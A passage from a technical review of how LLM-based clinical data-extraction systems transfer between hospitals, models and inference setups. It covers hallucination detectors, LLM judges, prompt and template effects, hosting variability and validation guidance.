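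Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained hallucination detectors for five open-weight models. They asked the models factual questions and used Claude with web search to label each name, date or citation in the answers as supported or not. Each detector predicts those labels from its own model's hidden states. The best version for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.90 on long answers. On text from the other four models, each detector's AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text.

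Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, trained a detector on one model's hidden states and applied it directly to another's. Across five pairs of models, the AUC was 0.47 to 0.52, which is about chance.

| | Obeso and colleagues | CHORD pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Another model | Another model |
| Whose hidden states the detector used | Its original model's | The other model's |
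| Result | AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score | AUC 0.47 to 0.52 |

In the test by Obeso and colleagues, the detector's original model processed the other model's text, so the classifier received the same kind of numbers it had learned from. In the CHORD pilot, the numbers came from a different network. The 700th number in Llama's hidden state has no fixed relation to the 700th in Qwen's, and the two lists may differ in length.

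A hospital that replaces Llama with Qwen could therefore keep its Llama-based detector, but it would have to keep Llama running and pass every Qwen output through it. If the hospital attached the old classifier to Qwen instead, the flags would be close to random. The hospital might not need new labels to train a replacement, because Obeso and colleagues found that a detector for Mistral worked about equally well when trained on labelled text from Llama 3.1 8B.

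Detectors can also work on an unfamiliar model's hidden states if designed to. The full CHORD method uses relations among hidden states across layers and tokens, and is trained on several models at once. On model families left out of training, it averaged about 0.8, compared with 0.49 to 0.52 for four published detectors and 0.71 to 0.74 for the best method that needs no training.

None of this shows that the detectors would work well for extraction. Obeso and colleagues built theirs to find claims that are false in the world, and did not explicitly target text that contradicts a supplied document. A dose of 850 mg is wrong only because it doesn't match the note. Even on the task they were built for, the best detectors caught about 70 percent of fabricated items in long answers while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the genuine ones.

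### Detectors on new models and new kinds of text

Itkin's detector uses nothing from inside the model that wrote the text, so incompatible hidden states are not a problem. It combines 33 measurements for each word, including overlap with the source, entailment, and how unlikely the word is according to a small separate model. The test texts were answers, summaries and descriptions that six models from 2023 or earlier wrote from supplied documents. The mean AUC was 0.840 when the training data included all six models, and 0.808 when the detector was tested on each model after training on the other five. The lowest AUC in the second test was 0.781, for GPT-4.

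Changing the dataset lowered the detector's AUC more than changing the model did. After training on a different collection of questions and answers, the detector had an AUC of 0.744 on the original test texts, a drop of 0.096, compared with 0.032 for an unseen model. The other collection had only a third as many training examples, which may explain part of the 0.096 drop. When the detector was trained on the original collection and tested on the other, its AUC was 0.634.

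Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, found a similar pattern with GURI, a detector that uses the ten most likely tokens at each step and their probabilities. They moved it between three open-weight models without retraining. In 17 of 18 moves, it beat an older detector that used only the probabilities and was also moved without retraining. But it beat the older detector in only five of the 18 when the older detector was trained on the new model. A team with labelled outputs from its new model would therefore usually have got better results by training the older detector on them.

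GURI also failed when the kind of question changed. Two of its datasets contained questions without supporting text, and the third included a passage with each question. When the detector was trained on one kind and tested on the other, its AUC averaged 0.53, even with the same model. It scored 0.73 to 0.78 when both training and testing used questions with passages, so there were useful signals to learn. Extraction always includes a document, so a detector trained on questions without one could be useless for extraction.

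Medical detectors also transferred poorly between datasets. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the internal activity of four open-weight models as they answered medical questions. The questions came from four datasets, two of exam questions and two of questions about research abstracts. The table averages the published AUCs.

| Model | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
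|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Half of the 48 transfers between datasets scored between 0.45 and 0.55, but some scored much higher. A Llama detector trained on one set of exam questions scored 0.762 on a second set, compared with 0.785 for a detector trained on the second set itself.

Pooling the datasets made some detectors look better than they were. Meditron's detector had an AUC of 0.796 on all four sets together, but only 0.61 and 0.58 when trained and tested within each set of exam questions. Meditron got more than 70 percent of the exam questions wrong and only 5 percent of the larger set of abstract questions. A detector using only the dataset each question came from would therefore have had a pooled AUC of 0.77. For Llama, that figure would be 0.67, well below its detector's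 actual 0.86. A hospital that pools tidy letters with messy notes could likewise overestimate its detector, which might mostly be recognising the type of document.

### Why a stable AUC does not make a threshold safe

A team that uses a detector as a filter has to choose a threshold score above which to flag a value. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same on another model or site even if the threshold no longer works there.

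Suppose a detector's scores are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 for errors and between 0.2 and 0.5 for correct values. A threshold of 0.55 separates them perfectly. With a new model, every score drops by 0.2. The errors now score 0.4 to 0.7 and the correct values 0 to 0.3, so the AUC is still 1, but the threshold misses half the errors. If every score had risen by 0.2 instead, the threshold would have flagged half the correct values.

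The share of flagged answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. In the study by Vankadaru and colleagues, Llama's detector had a higher AUC than Meditron's. At thresholds that caught 80 percent of wrong answers, it also flagged a smaller share of the correct ones, about 24 percent compared with 34. But only 47 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 75 percent for Meditron, because Llama got 21 percent of the questions wrong and Meditron 56 percent. Upgrading to a more accurate model can therefore increase the share of a reviewer's time spent on false alarms.

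### Checkers that miss what is absent

A second language model can check for omissions by comparing the output with the whole source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such models, known as judges, by having them compare notes of medical consultations with the transcripts. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed in a single error. In 293 of the test pairs, one note lacked a fact that the other included, and in 202, one note had an added or altered fact.

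The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, which varied in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times. The judges ranked the flawed note below the clean one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Ties count as half, and chance is 50 percent. The difference remained when a Gemini judge replaced the GPT one.

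Asking about completeness mostly made the judges stricter overall. The versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of clean ones. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard to detect because, unlike an added fact, they don't give the judge a sentence to check.

The judge performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. One version did this in separate steps and flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. The other used a single prompt, with room for the model to reason, and flagged any note scoring below 10 out of 10.

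| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the scoring judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, fact by fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

On a smaller set of pairs, giving an ordinary judge a list of facts raised its success at ranking omissions only from 57 to 63 percent, while requiring a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 79 percent. The separate verdicts also show which fact is missing, so a flag is quicker to check, but they cost about $0.45 per note, compared with $0.05 for the single prompt.

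When the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the separate steps caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. The score from the separate steps was also worse than the ordinary judges' at detecting added or altered facts, so a team using the separate steps would need another check for unsupported content.

The improvement warrants some caution because Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI output, and because the researchers built the test pairs by listing facts from transcripts, much as the winning methods do. However, a simpler fact-by-fact method with its own prompts ranked omissions just as well. A physician also sided with the separate steps over the best ordinary judge in all ten disagreements reviewed, although the physician was one of the paper's authors.

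The single prompt's threshold transferred better to a new judge model than to new notes. On the smaller set, it caught 32 percent of omissions with GPT and 34 percent with Gemini, while false alarms rose from 2 percent with GPT to 6 percent with Gemini. On 261 real notes from commercial products, it caught 85 percent of notes with a known omission but also flagged 44 percent of the notes that reviewers had cleared. Real notes leave out more small things, so only 56 percent of the cleared ones scored a perfect 10, compared with at least 90 percent of the clean test notes. After the researchers reset the threshold on the real notes, it caught 32 percent of those with a known omission, with 5 percent false alarms.

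Extraction may be an easier case because its fields already form a list. A checker can search the note for the specific information missing from each blank field, such as the date of the next visit. This would help less with open-ended fields such as "all current medicines", where a missing drug leaves no blank. Fox and colleagues did not test extraction into fixed fields.

### Instructions that name one hospital's own terms

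A team can also try to prevent site-specific errors by writing local knowledge into the prompt. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) did this for de-identification, the removal of names, dates and other details that could identify a patient. They used 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifying details.

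The first prompt listed the 18 categories of identifier in US privacy rules. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifying details, of which 61 were specific to the institution, mostly abbreviations such as "TCH" or the names of buildings. Adding instructions that named four kinds of local identifier, with examples, reduced those 61 misses to 13. Overall recall rose from 0.958 to 0.975, but precision fell from 0.881 to 0.807 because the model also began to remove clinical content. Adding examples of text to keep raised precision to 0.829 and lowered recall slightly, to 0.969.

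These gains don't show that the instructions would work at another hospital, because the team wrote the instructions after reading the errors on the same 100 notes. In the extreme case, a prompt that listed all 61 missed terms could recover every one and still be useless on notes with other terms. Palacios and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had 49 notes from another collection at the same hospital but used only the first prompt on them, so the study has no result for the added instructions on unseen notes.

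Another hospital could copy the method of finding what its model misses and naming those items in the prompt. A general instruction to remove building names might help there too, but the hospital would need to replace the examples. Even at the original hospital, the instructions did not suit every model. They lowered the recall of MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, by 0.141.

The labels also affected how useful the instructions appeared. The models removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all were real identifiers. The team then corrected the labels on ten notes, which lowered the first prompt's recall on those notes from 0.972 to 0.847. Recall with the added instructions was 0.980. The incomplete labels had hidden most of the benefit on these notes, although the team chose them because the models and annotators disagreed most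 on them.

### Errors that several models share

An agreement filter works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction* (Poser, Klimas and colleagues, 2026) used one on 30 German reports about patients with multiple sclerosis. Three commercial models from different companies filled in 18 fields per report, and the filter kept a value if at least two of them agreed.

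The three models' individual answers differed from the reference on 58, 60 and 52 of the 540 values. The agreed answers differed on 36, and in each case at least two models had given the same non-matching answer. If the models' errors had been independent within each field, two or more models would have been wrong on only about 28 values. On some of those, their wrong answers would have differed from each other, so the filter could have caught them.

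The filter's benefit varied by field. When extracting whether the patient used a walking aid, the models made 5, 6 and 7 errors, and 6 remained after filtering. For disease activity on brain scans, they made 3, 2 and 1, and none remained. Many of the remaining differences were defensible readings of the report. The final rate of true errors was 1.48 percent, or about 8 values, but Poser and colleagues excluded values without agreement instead of counting them as errors. They had also refined the prompt over nine rounds on the same 30 reports, so the rate at another hospital could be higher.

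The de-identification study measured shared omissions more directly. Among its four best models, 20.3 percent of misses were common to all four. Each of these models missed less than a tenth of the identifiers, so if their errors were independent, all four would almost never have missed the same one. The shared misses were mostly ambiguous partial dates and local identifiers.

Palacios and colleagues also tried 14 combinations of several models or several passes, and none had a higher F1 than a single pass with their best prompt. An agreement filter may be least useful for a new hospital's own abbreviations and names, because models that don't know them can all make the same mistake.

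## The same model weights run with different local software

Two hospitals can use the same model, prompt and filter and still extract different values from the same note. The download contains the model's parameters, but each hospital also needs an inference program to load them, arrange the input text and pick the output one token at a time. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) surveyed 200 such programs.

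### How a setting can change a field

The invented diabetes note shows what can go wrong.

| Setting | What can differ between sites | Possible effect on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 16, 8 or 4 bits per parameter | Rounding tips a close choice, and the stroke field changes from blank to "yes" |
| Message template | Where the instructions go and which markers surround them | The model ignores the rule to include only facts about the patient |
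| Inference program | The order of calculations, or which settings it supports | A close choice changes although the prompt is the same |
| Decoding | How much randomness the program allows | Foot sensation is "normal" in one run and "reduced" in the next |
| Context limit | How much text the model can take | The program drops the last line, so the next visit stays blank |
| Forced format | Which tokens the program allows | The frequency field accepts only numbers, so "twice daily" becomes 2 or a blank |

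The message template is easy to overlook because the program applies it automatically. The template adds markers that the model learned in training, such as one that opens the user's turn. Many templates, but not all, have a separate place for general instructions, called the system message.

Ordinary documents can exceed a program's context limit. More than a quarter of the Hungarian pathology reports described below were longer than 4,096 tokens, so a program with that limit would truncate them even before adding the prompt.

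The order of calculations matters because computers round as they go. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. *Vosti* (2026) reports that in two inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, the other requests in a batch can change a model's internal results for the same text. These differences are not necessarily bugs, and they alter a field only when two possible tokens are almost equally likely.

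### Three local models and 70 admission notes

*Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small local models return usable output at all. The models had to improve the wording of admission notes from a Taiwanese hospital without changing any facts, and return a JSON object with four fields: the revised note, a list of changes, anything unclear and any safety concerns. This task is editing rather than extraction, but the output has to pass the same kind of check.

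The team ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 4-bit weights, on a desktop computer using the program LM Studio. Each model processed 70 notes three times under each of two conditions, which gave 1,260 outputs. The prompt described the JSON format in both conditions, and LM Studio also enforced it in one of them.

| Model | Valid at first attempt, prompt only | Still invalid after a retry, prompt only | Valid at first attempt, enforced |
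|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97–99% | 0 of 210 | 100% |
| Med42 8B | 96–97% | 2 of 210 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 74–79% | 42 of 210 | 100% |

Retrying fixed only 8 of Mistral's 50 invalid outputs. Ten notes failed in all three runs and accounted for 30 of the 42 final failures, so a database built this way would keep omitting the same patients. If those notes had something in common, such as listing many medicines, the remaining records would be a biased sample.

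The first column also depends on the team's cleaning script. Llama put introductory text before every valid answer and wrapped 80 percent of them in code-block markers. The script removed both. At a site whose software accepted only plain JSON, all of Llama's answers would fail, while up to 76 percent of Mistral's would pass.

Mistral's template had no system message, so the team had put the instructions at the start of the user's message. To test whether this placement mattered, the team ran Llama with the same instructions in each position, ten times per note. Invalid first attempts rose from 12 of 700 (1.7 percent) with the instructions in a separate system message to 55 of 700 (7.9 percent) with them in the user's message. After a retry, 2 were still invalid with the system message and 35 without it.

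Placement therefore matters, but it may not be the main cause of Mistral's failures. Mistral failed on 24 percent of first attempts, three times Llama's rate with the same placement. Mistral could be more sensitive to placement than Llama, but the team could not run Mistral with both placements.

Enforcing the format made the structure of the output reliable, but the models still edited the notes differently. A script measured the share of numbers in each original note that reappeared in the revised one. With enforcement, the median share was 70 percent for Mistral, 43 percent for Med42 and 33 percent for Llama. Llama's median was 50 percent without enforcement, so it lost more numbers when the format was enforced.

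No clinician judged whether any of the revised notes were correct. The counts of missing numbers only suggest possible errors, because a missing number may have been redundant and the script can miscount. For example, if a model rewrote "500 mg" as "500mg", the script would count the dose as lost.

### Two layouts of the same output template

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues, 2026) compared model output with correct answers for 1,342 Portuguese reports on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The models had to find two pressure measurements, FFR and iFR, which show how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. Each report had ten fields, five for each measurement, and 86 percent of all fields were correctly empty.

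The team wrote two prompts that differed only in the layout of the JSON template. One listed the ten fields in a row, with names such as "right coronary FFR". The other grouped them by artery, with FFR and iFR under each. All models ran at temperature 0 without reduced-precision weights.

The table gives approximate error counts, calculated from the published precision and recall for prompts without examples. A false value is a value entered in a field that should have been empty.

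| Model | False values, flat list | Missed values, flat list | False values, grouped | Missed values, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 240 | 210 | 230 | 210 |
| Llama 3 8B | 240 | 210 | 480 | 230 |
| Mistral 7B | 250 | 220 | 790 | 370 |
| MedGemma 4B | 230 | 210 | 100 | 800 |

The four models look interchangeable when the fields are in a flat list. Grouping the fields barely affected GPT-OSS, whose F1 went from 0.877 to 0.881, but lowered Mistral's from 0.874 to 0.714. Mistral also produced three times as many false values, while MedGemma produced fewer but missed almost four times as many real ones. A hospital that grouped its template's fields would need a different filter for each model.

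Mistral did even worse with the grouped layout when the prompt included examples. Its F1 was 0.600 with ordinary examples and 0.311 with examples containing deliberately implausible values. The script that turned the output into a table could account for some of the lower scores, if it handled the grouped layout less well. The scores for prompts with examples also call for some caution, because the paper gives Llama, GPT-OSS and MedGemma identical scores on all five measures with the flat list and ordinary examples, which may be a copying error.

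Enforcing the format made the results worse. With the flat list and no examples, F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.816 for Llama, from 0.877 to 0.723 for GPT-OSS, from 0.874 to 0.591 for Mistral and from 0.880 to 0.517 for MedGemma. Without enforcement, MedLlama, another medical model, returned the wrong format for all 1,342 reports. Enforcement made every output valid, but without examples the model found about 1 in 1,000 measurements. Its accuracy was still 86 percent because most fields were supposed to be empty.

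Enforcement may not be the only cause of these drops, since the team also moved most of the instructions into the field descriptions. The enforced format, unlike the one used at the opioid clinics, may also have lowered the results by leaving no room for reasoning before the values.

The output format also affected how well source matching worked. This filter deleted values that did not appear in the report. When the format was enforced, it removed about 540 of GPT-OSS's 760 false values but added about 115 missed ones. Without enforcement, it removed almost no false values. Some deleted values were correct but did not match the report because the models had repaired typing errors, such as "089" for 0.89.

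### Temperature in the CIDER pathology system

CIDER, a system for extracting data from pathology reports, was much more stable. In *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026) used it to extract seven fields, including the organ and the tumour's size and stage, from 2,073 Hungarian reports. CIDER ran Qwen3-VL-32B with 8-bit weights in vLLM and constrained the output to a fixed format.

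The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how readily the program picks a less likely token.

| Field | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Organ | 95.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Lymph node stage | 92.4% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Type of tumour | 87.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| Tumour size | 78.0% | 79.5% | 78.9% | 77.4% |

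Accuracy on each field varied by about two points at most, and all outputs were valid. Three repeat runs at temperature 0.1 gave almost identical results. Judging by the run times, CIDER processed about ten reports at once, so any effect of batching on these totals must have been small.

The definition of temperature helps to explain this. For two competing tokens:

odds at temperature t = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/t)

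Temperature has the most effect on fields where the likeliest tokens have similar probabilities. Suppose the report clearly states the organ, and at temperature 1 the right token is 999 times as likely as the only alternative. At temperature 2, the odds fall to about 32 to 1, so the program still picks the right token 97 percent of the time. If the odds at temperature 1 are only 7 to 3, the program picks the less likely token 30 percent of the time. That rises to about 40 percent at temperature 2 and falls to about 1 percent at temperature 0.2.

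CIDER's outputs were also short, with a median of 63 tokens, some of which were fixed by the format. A rewritten admission note is much longer, so there are more places where an unlikely token can change the text that follows. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, can also reduce this risk by excluding unlikely tokens at any temperature.

These results are compatible with those of Yang's and Morgado's teams, which held temperature constant and changed the model's input or how it had to answer. Posta and colleagues used one model and one prompt, so they did not test whether CIDER would remain stable with a different template. The model's size and age may also matter, since GPT-OSS was also stable when the layout changed. Stability under one decoding change does not guarantee stability under another. In the London study, switching to beam search changed precision and recall by different amounts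 at the two hospitals.

CIDER's accuracy figures also leave out invented values, the kind of error that Mistral made most often with the grouped template. The researchers scored only fields that people had filled in for the reference database. The database had no tumour stage for 1,136 reports. CIDER supplied one for 713 of them, and nobody independently checked those 713 stages. If a higher temperature had made the model invent more stages in those reports, the accuracy figures would not have changed.

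### One model at many hosting providers

Direct comparisons between local installations are scarce, but companies that host open-weight models make the same choices about numerical precision, software and limits. Testers have compared these hosts on tasks such as difficult exam questions. The scores do not predict extraction accuracy, but they show how much the performance of one model can vary between hosts.

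*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics at 11 providers. The median score over 32 runs was 93.3 percent at six providers, 80.0 percent at Microsoft Azure and 36.7 percent at CompactifAI, which specialises in heavily compressed models. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested level of reasoning and always used "medium". After an update, its score rose to 93.3 percent.

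The differences persisted into 2026. *Token Arena* (2026) found that scores for 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120b spanned 9.5 points on the same competition and 4.8 points on a broader measure of quality. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own copy of each model as a reference. In August, it found that most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, but some hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on hard reasoning questions because they cut answers off too early. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on calling external tools, compared with 37 percent for the reference. Like extraction, tool calling requires output in a fixed format that software can parse.

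By November, ten of the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* had reached at least 97 percent of the reference score. The two lowest had reached 78 and 81 percent.

Some low scores reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of several open models on graduate-level science questions. GLM-4.6's accuracy ranged from around 80 percent to below 40 percent across 15 providers, according to The Decoder. Some providers returned empty or shortened replies or refused requests because of rate limits, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers. By comparison, changing the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss gave average scores between 74 and 80 percent, a range that could be due to chance.

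None of these comparisons isolates the effect of precision, because hosts differ in several ways at once and do not always say what they run. *compar:IA* (2026), about a French government site for comparing models, warns that some providers may use lower-precision weights without disclosing it. Providers can also offer different variants and context limits under the same model name, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). A hospital that tries out a model through a host may therefore get different results when it runs the model on its own installation.

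### What a site has to record

Saha and Edgcomb's list of settings, described earlier, is a good start, but the cases above show that a repeatable record needs more detail.

| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Source, revision, exact file name and precision |
| Message | The complete text sent to the model, including the template's markers |
| Program | Name, version, launch options, hardware and number of documents processed together |
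| Decoding | Method, temperature, top-k, top-p, random seed and level of reasoning |
| Limits | Maximum input and output, and how many documents or answers the program cut |
| Output | The exact template, and whether and how the program enforced it |
| Processing afterwards | Cleaning script, filters, number of retries and how failures count |

The exact file matters because different people may convert the same model. Yang and colleagues used third-party conversions of both Llama-based models, so another hospital that downloads "Llama 3 8B" could get a different file.

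Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* includes useful examples of such records. They give the program's version, the precision of the weights and most of the launch options. Some identify the software package by a digest, a code calculated from its contents. The record for gpt-oss-120b identifies the package only by a version label, which someone could later attach to a different package, and it doesn't give the revision of the weights.

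The program may not apply the requested settings, so recording them is not enough. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels on Amazon Bedrock because the setting never reached the model. Output length can reveal this kind of fault. In Artificial Analysis's August tests, the lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference.

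A site should therefore save the raw outputs for a small set of invented notes and share the notes, outputs and settings. A second site can run the same notes and compare the extracted fields and output lengths. Both sites should run each note several times, because outputs can vary between runs at one site even at temperature 0, and a small difference between sites may be no larger than that variation.

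## What evidence is needed before reuse at a new site or with a new model

A hospital that wants to reuse an extraction system will seldom find a published test that matches its plans. Shankar and colleagues reviewed nine breast pathology studies, and only one included external validation, which was narrow. Its developers had worked mainly on kidney cancer reports, then checked three breast cancer markers in 53 reports from a public collection. The review lists an external validation score only for GPT-4o, a proprietary model, and none for an open-weight model.

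A study can also include several hospitals without testing transfer. One team in the review pooled reports from four Calgary hospitals, then trained and tested its models on the pooled reports. Shankar and colleagues counted this as internal validation because the training data included reports from every hospital in the test.

Artificial reports are a poor substitute for local ones. In another of the nine studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 97.8 percent on artificial test cases and 87.7 percent on real reports, a drop of about 10 points. Its accuracy on the artificial cases was 99.0 percent, but that is not comparable with the figure for real reports, which counts only values that the annotators had marked.

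Published tests also lag behind the available models. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), a study from Lausanne University Hospital, tested Llama 3.1 from July 2024 and a Mistral model from January 2025. By August 2026, hosting companies were offering GLM-5.2, a much newer open-weight model that none of the extraction studies described above had tested. A hospital that adopts such a model has to rely largely on its own tests.

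### Whether tests at several sites are enough

Researchers disagree about how much testing each site has to do. Some think a task with clear definitions is safe to reuse widely once it has worked at several sites. Others think every site must test the system on its own records and keep testing it.

The Mayo Clinic's radiology prompt gives the first view some support, since Llama 3.1 70B averaged 93.6, 93.2 and 91.0 percent at three hospitals. A standard formula turns such scores into a likely range for the next site:

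likely range = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of sites and s is the standard deviation of their scores. For a range that should include the next site's score 95 percent of the time, the multiplier t is 4.3 with three sites and 2.3 with ten. The three hospitals' average scores give a range of about 86 to nearly 100 percent for a fourth hospital. Ten sites with the same spread would narrow it to 89 to 96 percent. But on one finding the three hospitals scored 96, 82 and 78 percent, which gives a range of 38 to 100 percent. The formula also assumes that the next site resembles the earlier ones, which were all large US academic hospitals.

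Youssef, Pencina and colleagues set out the second view in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). They object that researchers often choose outside datasets for their availability rather than for how well they represent the places that will use the model. They are especially doubtful about models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given the differences in patients and care.

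Under their proposal, each site first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, where staff compare the output with the correct answers but do not act on it. The site fine-tunes the model on the data it has collected and repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use.

This argument is about models that predict patient outcomes. Extraction should transfer better in one respect, because the answer is in the document and "metformin 500 mg" means the same in every city. But what the document contains, and where, depends on how the hospital works, as the VA's template text and the scattered diagnoses in Taitung showed. Local fine-tuning also has a drawback. If ten hospitals each adapt the prompt or the weights, a test of one hospital's configuration is weaker evidence about the other nine.

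*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that a sepsis prediction model from the record-system company Epic had an AUC of only 0.63 in an external validation, far below the advertised figure. Youssef and colleagues note that Epic later said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. The case shows why hospitals should test locally and why external validation is valuable.

Other papers mostly combine the two approaches. According to *From bedside to bench*, external validation is essential for any tool used outside the setting where it was developed, and researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to the planned use. A tool for one hospital needs tests on that hospital's later records and perhaps a silent trial, while tests across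 institutions matter most for a tool meant for wider use. *TRIAGE* favours tests at several institutions, with results reported separately for each.

Many hospitals would struggle to test everything themselves. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a survey of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, in which 61 percent evaluated accuracy locally and 44 percent checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did so less often. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* describes shortages of staff, equipment and data for this work.

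If every site had to run a full study, some of these hospitals would probably use the tool untested. A network could instead run one large validation and ask each small site for a shorter check. Skipping the local check is hard to justify for extraction, because the errors occurred in different fields even where the Mayo prompt's average performance held up. Results from other sites are most useful for showing which fields to check first.

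### Reporting guidelines and regulators

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting medical studies. Several of its 50 detailed items would help a hospital judge whether a result might transfer. Authors should report the model's version, the dates of the oldest and newest text, the prompt and the data behind it, the settings, and the number and background of the annotators.

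The checklist has two gaps for extraction. Its item on the presence and type of errors applies only to certain tasks, such as summarising and translation, so a team that classes its extraction task as classification or text processing could skip it. The checklist also covers the characteristics of the records from each source, but its performance item does not require a separate score for each source, so a study could meet every item and still publish one pooled accuracy figure.

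Gallifant and colleagues warn against "single-point estimates that proclaim universal validation", but they stress that their reporting checklist does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies and found that many omitted basic details of the model's setup and prompts.

According to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, the College of American Pathologists uses "verification" for a technical test on curated data and "validation" for a test of the whole process where people will use it. By these definitions, most published accuracy figures for extraction are verification results.

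The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency expects developers to validate AI devices in the population that will use them, and that it planned to issue final guidance on managing these devices over their lifetime.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA also lets a developer submit a plan for future changes and then make them without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the plan should list specific, verifiable changes and state whether each applies everywhere or only at certain sites. A change that falls outside the plan or doesn't meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission.

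Many extraction tools probably fall outside these rules. Covington's *what fda guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) lists four conditions under which software that advises clinicians is not a device, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. A tool that only fills a research table gives no advice. Still, a hospital could borrow the idea of a change plan by writing down the test and the pass mark before it looks at a new model's results.

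Different guidance applies when a company uses extracted data to support a drug application. Al-Faruque (2024), in *FDA finalizes guidance on RWD from electronic health records*, reports that the FDA's guidance covers the validation of study variables and the analysis of possible misclassification. For a yes-or-no field, one common correction is:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

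In the earlier two-site example, the model flagged 7.55 percent of notes at the site where the finding was rare. With a recall of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the formula gives the correct share, 3 percent. If specificity at that site were 93 percent, the same flags would imply a true share of only 0.7 percent. Researchers who use another hospital's specificity can therefore get a badly wrong answer even after correcting for the model's errors.

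### The Lausanne protocol

The Lausanne team offers other hospitals a four-step protocol for testing models themselves:

1. Define the task and the kinds of error that matter.
2. Build a test set from representative local records.
3. Measure performance, reasoning and safety.
4. Study the failures and use them to refine the system.

The team's results show why the first step matters. In one test, the models had to find two planted sentences about a purple dinosaur called Jackson in long French discharge letters, and Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.998. When the same model had to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 letters, its F1 was 0.21, and the best of the six models reached only 0.35. A hospital that tested only simple retrieval would have badly overestimated how well the models could extract clinical information.

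The fourth step can reveal problems that a score does not explain. Meditron3 8B, a medical model, scored zero at finding patients' names. The team read the output and found that the model had returned "John Doe" for every record. The researchers suspect that safety training caused this, but they could not test it.

The protocol does not set a sample size or a pass mark, and some of the team's own samples were very small. The researchers argue, reasonably, that repeated serious errors in as few as ten cases are enough to show that a model is unreliable. But a small sample without errors is much weaker evidence of safety. The 20 letters translated by Mistral Small contained no invented content, but the true rate could still be about 14 percent.

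### Registry questions sorted by ambiguity

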